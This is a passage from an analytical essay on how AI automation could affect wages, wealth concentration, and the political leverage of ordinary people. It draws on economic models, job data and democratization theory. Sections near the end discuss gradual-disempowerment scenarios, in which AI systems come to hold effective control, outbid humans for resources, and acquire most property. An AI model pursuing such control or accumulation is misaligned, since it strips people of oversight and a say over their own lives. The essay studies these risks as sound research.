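| Before automation | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Just after | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| When the wage has recovered | 0.8 | 12.25 | 9 | 0.6 | 7% |

At first, automation leaves output unchanged and cuts the wage by two-thirds, moving that income from workers to owners. As capital accumulates, it makes the remaining human work more valuable. The wage returns to its original level of 0.6 when K reaches 12.25, but by then the economy produces nine times as much as before. That takes about 51 years if capital grows by 5% a year and 14 years if it grows by 20%.

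Wages take longer to recover as automation gets closer to complete. At a = 0.99, recovery takes 168 years at 5% growth and 45 years at 20%. At a = 1, labour adds nothing to output, and no amount of capital restores the wage.

The 14-year recovery falls within Gawdat's 12 to 15 years only because capital in that case doubles about every four years. No large economy has sustained growth close to that rate for long.

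The example is highly simplified. It has one kind of worker, no government and no new tasks. Workers own no capital, automation arrives overnight, and the rate of capital growth is unexplained. Starting from K = 1 also skews the result, because automation then has no productivity effect. With K = 100, increasing automation first raises the wage and then lowers it. The wage is 1 without automation, rises to about 2.8 at a = 0.44, falls to 1.6 at a = 0.8, and reaches zero at a = 1.

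### What the published models predict

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find the same rise and fall in a much richer model. Tasks in it differ in how much computation they need, and machines take over the least demanding ones first. Meanwhile, capital accumulates and makes people more productive at the tasks they still have. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, calls this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation goes too fast, wages can fall even if machines never take over every task.

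In Korinek and Suh's model, the path of wages depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If there are always harder tasks for people to move to, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise forever. If there is a maximum, wages collapse as machines approach it, which takes less than five years in the most aggressive scenario. After the collapse, labour and computing power earn equal returns, so a worker earns about as much as the hardware that could replace them. Output can then take off, but nothing makes wages catch up. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output.

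A temporary fall in wages could still outlast the workers it affects. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) distinguish robots, which replace workers, from traditional capital such as buildings, which makes workers more productive. They assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their main model, real wages fall in the short run and eventually rise, but the rise can easily take generations.

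The dip would also differ between workers. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) divide workers by their relation to AI. Replaceable workers do tasks such as routine coding, translation and customer service. Builders, such as machine-learning engineers, help to produce AI. AI makes other workers, such as nurses and managers, more productive.

In this model, an employer pays a replaceable worker no more than it would cost to have AI do the same job. As AI gets more productive, that cost falls, and so does the wage. Builders' wages rise faster than national income, while the wages of nurses and managers rise in line with it. Replaceable workers' wages stop falling when AI has pushed all of them out of their old jobs and into AI production, where they train and check the systems. Their wages are then a constant fraction of national income again.

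In the paper's illustration, each group starts with a third of national income. Its formulas imply that replaceable workers' share falls to a sixth, and that their wage drops by about 45% along the way. AI must then become six times as productive as it is at that low point before they earn what they did at the start. Their wages stop falling only if they can help to produce AI, and a capable enough AI would presumably not need much human training or checking.

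Retraining would let more people earn the builders' wage, but it would not narrow the gap between builders and replaceable workers during the transition. In the competitive version of the model, all income is paid as wages, so it shows how gains could become concentrated among some workers, but not how the gap between owners of capital and workers could grow.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) is more optimistic about the average worker. Average wages equal output per hour multiplied by the labour share. A lower share reduces wages directly, but they still rise if automation increases output enough. The paper proves that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per hour worked, assuming competition and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). It estimates that 12 rich countries all have a labour share above that level,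 so more automation would raise their average wages. In the United States, cutting the labour share by 1% of its value would raise the average wage by 2.4%. The US share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and Autor and Kausik attribute about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the share's decline.

These estimates come from economies where people still did most of the work, and automation can move the labour share past its best level as well as towards it. Autor and Kausik accept that some workers could lose while the average rises, and that a fall in the labour share caused by market power would lower wages. The 2.4% figure is also hard to rely on because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour, which depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, with the same fitted parameters, would change the sign of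 the estimated effect.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, also finds that AI raises wages, unless it replaces labour far more easily than the usual estimates suggest. But those estimates describe machines that could not do most jobs, and AGI by definition could do nearly all the cognitive ones. For the sequence claim, these models imply that a wage dip is possible but not inevitable, depending on how complete automation becomes and how fast it arrives.

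### Cheaper AI

What people can buy depends on prices as well as wages, and AI is getting cheaper very fast. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. Together, these figures imply that the price of a given amount of AI output fell by nearly 90% a year.

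Falling prices spread the gains beyond the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert. A few people who own all the oases can charge a lot for water. But if they keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Someone who could never afford a lawyer or a private tutor may soon get much of the same help for very little money.

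In Jackson and Kanik's model, cheap AI also pushes down the wages of workers it can replace. A monopoly that kept the price high would protect some of their pay, but it would slow the spread of AI and take a profit. Cheap AI also does little to lower the price of things like land, so a family that spends half its income on rent might gain little from it, just as Lancashire families gained little from cheap cotton when bread was expensive.

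### What the job figures show so far

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. It has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million under that trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

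A gap between a trend and an outcome does not show what caused it. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The timing also suggests these causes. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the main white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out. Their output has kept growing, as we would expect if AI were replacing staff or if overstaffed firms were cutting jobs.

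The people behind the count have mixed interests. RAISE US is a nonprofit with more than $500 million for retraining and similar programmes, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), which might prefer to play it down.

In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. This is some evidence that AI is reducing openings for junior workers. The evidence is weaker because the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which may have been largest in the same industries.

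In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied young workers using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in sales, but not for everything else that changed after 2022. ADP's clients are also not a random sample of employers.

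*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to Danish administrative records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies can be right, since a firm can stop hiring graduates without cutting anyone's pay. Both also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they provide little evidence about how those agents can affect a labour market.

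Employers' explanations for job cuts are hard to interpret. Barclays announced about 5,000 job cuts in October 2026 while expanding its use of AI, and its chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Observer's *Barclays' A.I. Bet Signals a New Era for Corporate Hiring* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab has found little sign of AI disrupting American employment overall. The lab's director suspects that some chief executives blame AI for cuts that have more to do with tariffs or interest rates.

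British figures have the same weakness. Garrett, in *The Barrel-Shaped Workforce*, cites a survey of 1,001 businesses in which 36% had cut entry-level roles in the past year, and roughly 60% of the biggest firms reported having fewer openings because of AI and automation. But FE News' *Milburn's first rung must teach something on purpose* points out that entry-level jobs were declining before ChatGPT, and that the minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds has risen 65% in five years. Garrett also warns that firms that hire no juniors now will be short of experienced staff by 2030, unless AI can do that work by then.

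The evidence so far suggests that young office workers face a harder job market, and that AI is probably one of several causes. It doesn't show that most people are losing income. But if the more pessimistic models are right, average wages could keep rising until automation was quite advanced, so rising averages today would not rule out a later collapse.

### Piketty's argument

When labour's share of income falls, it matters more who owns the capital. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next, unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a major war destroys fortunes. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better investment managers. The largest American university endowments, for example, earned higher returns than smaller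 ones between 1980 and 2010.

For this to make incomes ever more unequal, capital's share of income must not shrink as capital accumulates. Piketty thought the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was already above 1, which would make capital's share grow. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also note that capital's share long stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be a strange coincidence if capital could grow in value without workers. When the rich accumulated too much capital, its return fell and wages rose, so this source of inequality corrected itself.

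With full automation, that correction would stop working. Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty will probably be right about the future, and that almost everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when the change comes, or to whichever of their heirs save most and invest best.

Ownership is already much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. The richest 1% of households own 54% of household-owned public shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Many families have most of their wealth in a house, which isn't used to produce robots or software. The fastest-growing AI companies may also stay private, which would prevent small investors from buying shares in them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold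 19% now.

If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at a Gini of around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If the rich save at a higher rate, inequality keeps growing, and it grows faster when returns are high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90% of its returns while the other reinvests 60%. After 20 years, the thriftier family is a third richer than the other if returns are 5% a year, and more than four times as rich if they are 30%.

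Young people would find it especially hard to catch up. Today most of them build wealth by saving part of their wages. If wages were a negligible part of income, their wealth would depend almost entirely on what their parents had and chose to pass on.

### How far the concentration could go

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but disputes that the share would therefore rise to nearly 100%. People invest in a machine only if its earnings cover its loss of value and compensate them for waiting, perhaps by 3% to 5% a year. Faster AI progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so they have to earn more each year to be worth buying. If returns fall to that minimum as capital accumulates, the capital stock stops growing, and capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%.

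In the invented economy from earlier, this objection depends on whether the return on capital can fall far enough to make further investment not worthwhile. The return never falls below a², however much capital there is, so at a = 0.5 the minimum is 25% a year. If savers want 5% and machines lose 10% of their value each year, investment must return 15%, and capital grows without limit. But Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. Investment must then return 35%, so accumulation stops at K = 6.25, and workers keep 29% of income. At a = 0.8, the minimum return is 64%, so capital would keep growing even if machines lost value that fast.

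Albrecht is right that a capital share of nearly 100% is an extreme case, but even if the share settled at 70%, most people would get a much smaller part of what the economy produces than they do now, unless ownership changed. Albrecht's claim that labour would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it is too strong. A worker who is interchangeable with a robot can still earn what the robot earns, as in Korinek and Suh's scenario after the collapse. Whether anyone could live on that depends on how cheap robots become.

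Two other critics doubt that the world Trammell and Patel describe could exist. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it odd that AI would become so powerful yet stay under human control and the property law of 2025. He thinks humans would more likely lose control or, if abundance did come, change their ideas about property a great deal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Thompson in *Dos Capital* and makes a similar argument at length. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from the premises, but thinks they leave out the important questions, such as whether humans would still own the capital. He argues that AIs will be the best investors and end up with nearly all property if they are allowed to hold it, and will find it hard to do business if they are not.

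These are good objections to predictions about who will own galaxies, but they are weaker for the next decade or two, when AI companies will probably still have human shareholders and courts will probably still protect those shareholders. A larger share of income going to capital and very unequal ownership of that capital are enough to concentrate income in that period, and neither requires superintelligence.

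Mowshowitz also questions whether such inequality would be bad. He would happily have a thousand times what he has now and never age, even if other people owned galaxies. Trammell and Patel allow that absolute wages could be very high even with labour's share of income close to zero. That would count as a dystopian period only if most people also lost power or trustworthy social ties, and Mowshowitz concedes that great wealth tends to turn into power.

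### Countries that stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the poorer countries' underused labour. A poor country can import existing machines and methods, which quickly makes its workers more productive. Investors gain from supplying the machines because the workers are there to use them.

If machines no longer need workers, this advantage disappears. As a first approximation, each country's income per person would then stay in proportion to the capital per person its people owned at the start. A country that started with a tenth of another's capital per person would continue to have about a tenth of its income per person, even as both grew.

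Natural resources would help a few places. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the region's oil, not its workers. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so poor countries would receive only a small share of that income even if they owned all of them. Many do not own the resources within their borders, and foreigners hold about half of South Africa's.

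Full automation would also make it easier to build a factory anywhere, including in countries with few skilled workers. But if the factory employs nobody and its owners live abroad, the host country earns little from it beyond rent and whatever tax it can collect. Poor countries could therefore produce more without their incomes continuing to catch up with those of rich countries.

The argument depends on near-full automation, and the years before that could be better for poor countries. Cheap AI could give a rural clinic medical advice it could never have afforded, and people would still do the work that the advice improved. But countries that sell call-centre work or routine programming to richer ones could lose their export income early, because those jobs are among the easiest for AI to replace.

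## Whether the winners would have reason to share

If AI moves most income to the owners of capital, other people will live on what the owners choose to share or what governments can make them share. Gawdat expects the owners to see a basic income as a cost and cut it. But elites have given up wealth and power before, even when nobody had defeated them. One influential explanation is that they stood to lose more by fighting than by sharing. Several recent essays argue that AI could reverse this, leaving elites with less to lose by fighting.

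### Why elites extended the vote

Britain's ruling class extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time to people who had reason to tax that class. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) explain reforms like these as a way to avoid revolution.

In their model, an elite receives a share θ of national income. Everyone else can revolt and take over the economy, but the revolt destroys a share μ of income. The others get 1 − θ if they stay quiet and 1 − μ if they revolt, so revolt pays when

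θ > μ.

If revolt doesn't pay, the elite can ignore everyone else. If it does, the elite can try to prevent it in three ways. It can promise to redistribute income, but it may break the promise once the danger has passed. It can give everyone the vote, after which the majority sets the taxes. Or it can use force, which costs it a fraction κ of its income. When promises are too weak and the vote would satisfy people, the elite extends the vote if

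κ ≥ κ̃,

where κ̃ is the fraction of its income that it would lose in a democracy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people have a total income of 100, of which the ten richest get 55 and the other ninety get 45. A revolt would destroy 45 and leave 55 for the ninety, so they would gain from revolting. Taxes waste some of the total income. If the wasted fraction is half the square of the tax rate, a majority with the vote would choose a rate of 50%. That tax would raise 50, of which 12.5 would be wasted and 37.5 shared equally among all 100 people.

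| | The ten | The ninety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 55 | 45 |
| Revolt | 0 | 55 |
| A promise of the same taxes, with a 50% chance that the elite keeps it | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| The vote | 31.3 | 56.3 |
| Repression that costs 50% of income | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Repression that costs 10% of income | 49.5 | 40.5 |

The ninety would revolt rather than accept such a weak promise, but they would not revolt if they had the vote. The ten give them the vote only if repression would cost more than 43% of income. If it would cost less, they send in troops.

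One-off transfers fail because the threat comes and goes. A bad harvest or a lost war can bring crowds into the streets, but once they go home, the elite has no reason to keep paying. In Acemoglu's (2026) lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, transfers that the elite makes only under threat are worth 1 − β(1 − q) of what permanent transfers would be worth, where q is the chance of a threat in any later period and β is the weight people give to the next period relative to this one. With β = 0.9 and q = 0.1, they are worth 19% as much. The ninety in the example would accept them instead of the vote only if the elite faced a threat about 88% of the time. The slides also consider elites that keep paying in quiet periods for fear of the next revolt. Such elites can credibly promise more, but there is still a limit to what people will believe.

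*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that a working class that is always well organised is less likely to get the vote, because it can enforce transfers without the vote. They think this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before democracy, while Britain and France, where socialists were weaker, extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the 2000 article's first proposition, but the 2026 slides still give the same reason why promises fail.

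Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is the best candidate so far for a mechanism that would make a dystopian period sufficient for broadly shared gains. Rising inequality makes revolt more attractive, the threat of revolt wins people the vote, and voters then redistribute. In Gawdat's story, by contrast, people's misery does nothing to end the bad period. According to figures that Acemoglu and Robinson cite, the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. The correction was slow, though. The 1832 reform raised the electorate to only 813,000 in a country of about 24 million, and inequality kept rising for decades.

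### The evidence for the theory

Riots and machine-breaking preceded the 1832 Reform Act, and a riot in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 Act. Acemoglu and Robinson also quote Earl Grey, prime minister in 1831, who said he was reforming "to preserve, not to overthrow". But *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) argues that they misinterpret Grey and make errors in presenting the evidence.

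*Workers of the World, Unite!* tests the theory more broadly, without depending on what Grey meant. It covers European countries from 1820 to 1938 and uses revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat at home. It finds strong support for the theory, and some evidence that wars also triggered reform. The measure is sensible because a country's own reforms are unlikely to cause a revolution next door. But a revolution abroad can spread democratic ideals as well as fear, so the test can't fully separate their effects.

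Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also helped extend the vote, especially to women. If these mattered a lot, the prospects for sharing under AI are better than the model implies. An elite that shared power out of conviction, or because its factions needed allies, might keep sharing it after the threat of revolt had gone.

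### How automation changes the calculation

Repression has been difficult partly because people have to carry it out. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu tried to use the army to stop a democratic uprising, but the army sided with the demonstrators. Automated weapons and surveillance would be less likely to be turned against a ruler, provided they stayed under control. Repression also reduces production, since workers on strike or in prison make nothing for their employers. If machines do the work, that loss disappears. In the example, a fall in the cost of repression from 50% to 10% is enough to turn a democracy into a police state.

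Automation would probably also raise the elite's share of income. If the ten richest received 90 instead of 55, the others would have more to gain from revolt, but the ten would have more to lose from elections. They would prefer repression to the vote as long as repression cost them less than 83% of their income. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy tends to emerge at moderate levels of inequality. They suggest that Singapore has had too little inequality for a serious threat of revolt, while elites in apartheid South Africa and parts of Central America had so much to lose that they chose decades of repression.

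A revolt might also capture less wealth. A crowd that seizes a cotton mill can run it, but the owners of an AI system might be able to lock or erase it. If that destroyed 95% of income, ninety people who had shared 10 of every 100 units would be left with 5, so revolt would make them worse off. The elite would then not need to grant elections or use much force to prevent one.

People in rich countries already have the vote, so elites would have to take it away, which is harder than refusing to grant it. The simplest version of the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away, which is why people trust it more than a promise. AI puts that assumption in doubt, because people defend the vote partly with the same strikes and mass protests that won it. Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracies to be less stable when inequality is high and when the elite's wealth is easy to tax, as land is.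 Data centres resemble land because they are large and hard to move, but the profits from AI are much easier to move.

### From market power to political power

The essays on AI and leverage differ on how people would lose it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) starts with the market power of AI companies. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, deliberately describes a worst case and calls it a tail risk.

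In this scenario, governments want economic growth and fear falling behind rivals, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them, and guard their models as military secrets. Cheap capital lets the companies buy up chip makers, power suppliers and firms that sell AI applications. Their other customers become dependent on them, because a firm that has dismissed its staff and reorganised itself around AI can't easily go back. Its supplier can then raise prices until it takes most of the profit, which economists call the hold-up problem.

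The companies then turn their market power into political power. If they supply much of a country's mental work, they can withdraw it, which would have the effect of a national strike. They could also give an organisation they dislike a slightly worse AI agent, and the organisation would struggle to prove it. Governments would be in a weak position to resist, because mass unemployment would cut income tax revenue just as more people needed support. To raise the money from AI companies instead, governments would have to negotiate with them, and Carvalho expects the companies to gain a say in how it is spent.

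So the power to strike would pass from workers to owners, who could threaten to withdraw their models. But this depends on a few companies keeping a large lead. Carvalho thinks that became less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that anyone could download and run. If many suppliers offer models that are nearly as good, threatening to withdraw one gives its owner little power. Companies that build popular applications on the models could still become powerful, much as Google and Amazon did by building on the internet.

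### The end of mutual dependence

Carvalho's other argument applies even if the AI market stays competitive. Rich people have always needed poorer people to work, fight and invent. Even a feudal lord depended on his steward, his blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food, and custom bound him to them. Elites paid for schools and health care partly because they needed capable workers, and they would lose that reason if AI and robots did the work.

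The winners might not need customers. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, uses the profits to buy food and services, and pays tax at several points. If robots became good enough, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. It would then trade with almost nobody, and the state would have few transactions to tax.

This part of the scenario is hard to reconcile with Carvalho's own description of the chip industry. One company in Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors, using equipment that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. No family could make these chips on its estate, so even very rich people would have to trade with one another for a long time. But they would not necessarily have to trade with the general public, which is the part of the argument that matters most to whether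 they would share.

Carvalho also expects people to become less able and less willing to protest. He cites research which found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. This is direct evidence that AI can already make repression easier. His suggestion that personalised virtual worlds would pacify people and his worry that people will lose their skills are more speculative.

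Drago and Laine (2025) argue similarly in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AGI makes ordinary people unnecessary for production, states and companies will have no incentive to invest in them. They expect AI to start replacing workers in large office firms, through a process they call pyramid replacement. Suppose an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms will stop hiring juniors rather than dismiss everyone at once. As the systems improve, the firms will lay off the remaining juniors, then managers, and eventually everyone except the top executives. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine admit is the most speculative, some boards will replace the executives too.

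The hiring freeze of recent years fits the beginning of this account, though it could have other causes. If job losses do spread from the most junior workers upward, resistance would also be harder, because graduates who were never hired can't strike, and each group would lose its bargaining power while the people above it still had jobs to protect.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to culture and the state as well as the economy. They distinguish between deliberate influence, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike, and the influence people have because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers who will follow orders and officials who use their judgement in applying the law, so they can't ignore what those people want. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second kind of influence because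 we have never seen a society without it.

They argue that protecting the economy, culture or the state separately won't work, because pressure in one spreads to the others. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from automation can use the money to change public opinion and the law.

In their milder scenario, crime falls, public services improve and people may be rich in absolute terms. Elections continue, but voting changes very little because AI systems draft the laws, advise the politicians and carry out their decisions. This doesn't look like a dystopia, but it still falls short of broadly shared gains because people no longer have a say that matters. In their harsher scenario, people can't afford land, energy or even food because AI systems outbid them for scarce resources.

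### Who would end up in control

Carvalho expects a human elite to be in charge. He opens his essay with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States, and argues that the yogurt represents the economic and political elite that would emerge from the AI revolution. Drago and Laine also worry mainly about human power. They fear that today's hierarchy will become permanent, with whoever controls capital and AI at the top and no way for anyone else to rise.

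Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could lose control too, through the competitive pressure Gawdat describes in his second dilemma. In their account, people at every level hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals, without anyone choosing to put AI in charge. Gawdat expects this handover to rescue humanity, while Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be an effectively irreversible loss. They disagree about whether AI systems in charge would look after people who could no longer influence them.

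Whether a human elite or AI systems hold power affects how a bad period might end. A human elite can split, and a losing faction may look for popular support. Its members also grow old and have relatives outside the elite. If control has passed to a network of AI systems that nobody directs, there may be nobody to bargain with, and Acemoglu and Robinson's model no longer applies, because it requires an elite that understands the threat and can decide to make concessions.

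Human control is the more likely problem at first, since companies and governments still own the systems and can switch most of them off. But it can lead to AI control, because an elite that replaces its police and officials with AI to free itself from the public also becomes dependent on the AI.

### How well the oil analogy holds

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with valuable natural resources to be badly governed. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxes from productive citizens, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues draw the same comparison and add that such governments can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

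Political scientists dispute how strong the pattern is. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-dependent countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and its governments have kept much of the income for the public, partly in a national fund. Botswana has held regular elections since 1966 despite its dependence on diamonds, and its ruling party left office peacefully after losing in 2024. But strong institutions don't always survive. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while relying largely on oil, then slid into authoritarian rule.

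These cases suggest that having working institutions before the money arrives helps a great deal. That is mildly encouraging for today's rich democracies, which, like Norway, would already have such institutions when the wealth from AI arrived.

The Gulf monarchies don't quite fit the analogy either, because they share a lot of money with their citizens. Kuwait and Qatar provide free health care and schooling, and many citizens have well-paid government jobs. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending, which is what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts for an elite that faces a passing threat. But citizens of these countries have little power over their rulers, and the migrants who do much of the work receive far less. An AI economy run this way could make citizens comfortable without giving them political power.

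The analogy also understates the problem. Oil frees a government from needing taxes, but not from needing people. Norway depends on its nurses, soldiers and engineers, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay ordinary taxes. Even the Shah of Iran needed his oil workers, whose strike in late 1978 cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring him down. Norway shows that voters can keep control of wealth they did little to produce, but not that they would keep control if the state didn't need them for anything.

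### Whether people would fight back

All these accounts give the public a rather passive role. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this his main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* and to a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include only reinforcing feedback, in which each change makes the next one more likely. For example, a company might use profits from automation to lobby for more automation. In his view, they leave out feedback that slows the process, as when layoffs anger voters, who then restrict automation.

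He thinks the cause is technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised around those interpretations and changed how the technologies spread. He expects AI to divide people into those whose livelihoods depend on it, whom he calls "AI-loyalists", and those who have lost work or autonomy. Many in the second group would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. The European Union, China and the United States would also respond differently because their institutions are very different. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

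Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. If enough people believe that AGI will make them powerless, they may act strongly enough to redirect or stop its development, which would keep the prediction from coming true.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and argue that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop both, so it isn't quite fair to say that they ignore resistance. But they say little about what people would do before such weapons were ready, and Jedlička has a good point there.

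Jedlička's historical examples are less reassuring. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines from 1811, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines from 1830, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Yet Acemoglu and Robinson list both among the disturbances that led up to the 1832 Reform Act, so machine-breaking may have done more to change who could vote than to stop the machines. But the economy of that time could not run without workers. Jedlička also admits that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, and he does not say how to tell which outcome to expect.

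*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that in each, more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

On 3 November, US voters had a chance to act on such views. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

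These votes are better evidence of the public's leverage than the polls are, because AI companies need land and electricity, and local voters can make both harder to get. But the opponents' complaints were about utility bills, water and air pollution, and it is unclear how many also wanted to change who benefits from AI. Companies can also build elsewhere, including in countries that don't hold such votes. So the public reacts, as Jedlička predicts, but has not yet shown that it can change how the gains are distributed.

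### When a bad period could end itself

Winners might share without any pressure, because sharing would be cheap in a much richer economy. If the economy became nine times as large, paying everyone today's average income would cost about 11% of output, and a few generous owners might cover much of that. Carvalho doubts that they would feel obliged to, since elites who live apart from other people and never work with them may lose any sense of a common identity. Even if they did pay, the recipients would have no share in decisions and no way to object when the payments stopped.

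For a bad period to bring about its own end, the people who lose from it must have leverage over the people who gain. The most familiar way to exert it is to withhold their work, but they can also vote, refuse permits for power lines, or support one faction of the elite against another. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, as long as they are human.

An early, partial bad period is therefore more likely to correct itself than a late and complete one. If office workers lose their jobs while power stations, ports and police forces still need staff, they have allies who can stop the economy. The same suffering after full automation may have no political effect. A bad period could plausibly be enough to bring about a good outcome if it comes early, but this is very doubtful if it comes late, and the worst years may not come early.

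Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning also suggests that people should use their leverage, while they still have it, to demand something that is hard to take back, such as ownership of capital or legal control over how the state uses AI, rather than a promise of transfers. If they expect never to be a threat again, q is zero, and with β at 0.9 such a promise is worth only a tenth as much as permanent transfers.

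## How society could fragment

People can use their leverage over the winners only if enough of them act together. Social fragmentation, meaning the loss of shared facts, trust and cooperation between groups, makes that harder. Laid-off accountants and warehouse workers will struggle to campaign for the same tax if they disagree about whether AI took their jobs, or if each group expects the other to accept a separate deal.

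Small losses of trust can cause long delays. If a reform needs three groups to support it in the same year, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the reform has a 51% chance of passing in any given year and the average wait is about two years. If distrust cuts each group's chance to 50%, the reform's chance falls to 12.5% and the average wait rises to eight years. These numbers are made up, and real groups influence one another, but fragmentation could lengthen a bad period in this way even if something else started it.

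The damaging divisions are those within the majority, for example between Republicans and Democrats who have lost the same kind of job. By contrast, a split between the owners of AI and everyone else might help the larger side to organise. AI could widen the divisions within the majority by agreeing with every user, replacing friends, making persuasion and fakery easier, or discouraging people from learning.

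### AI that agrees with everyone

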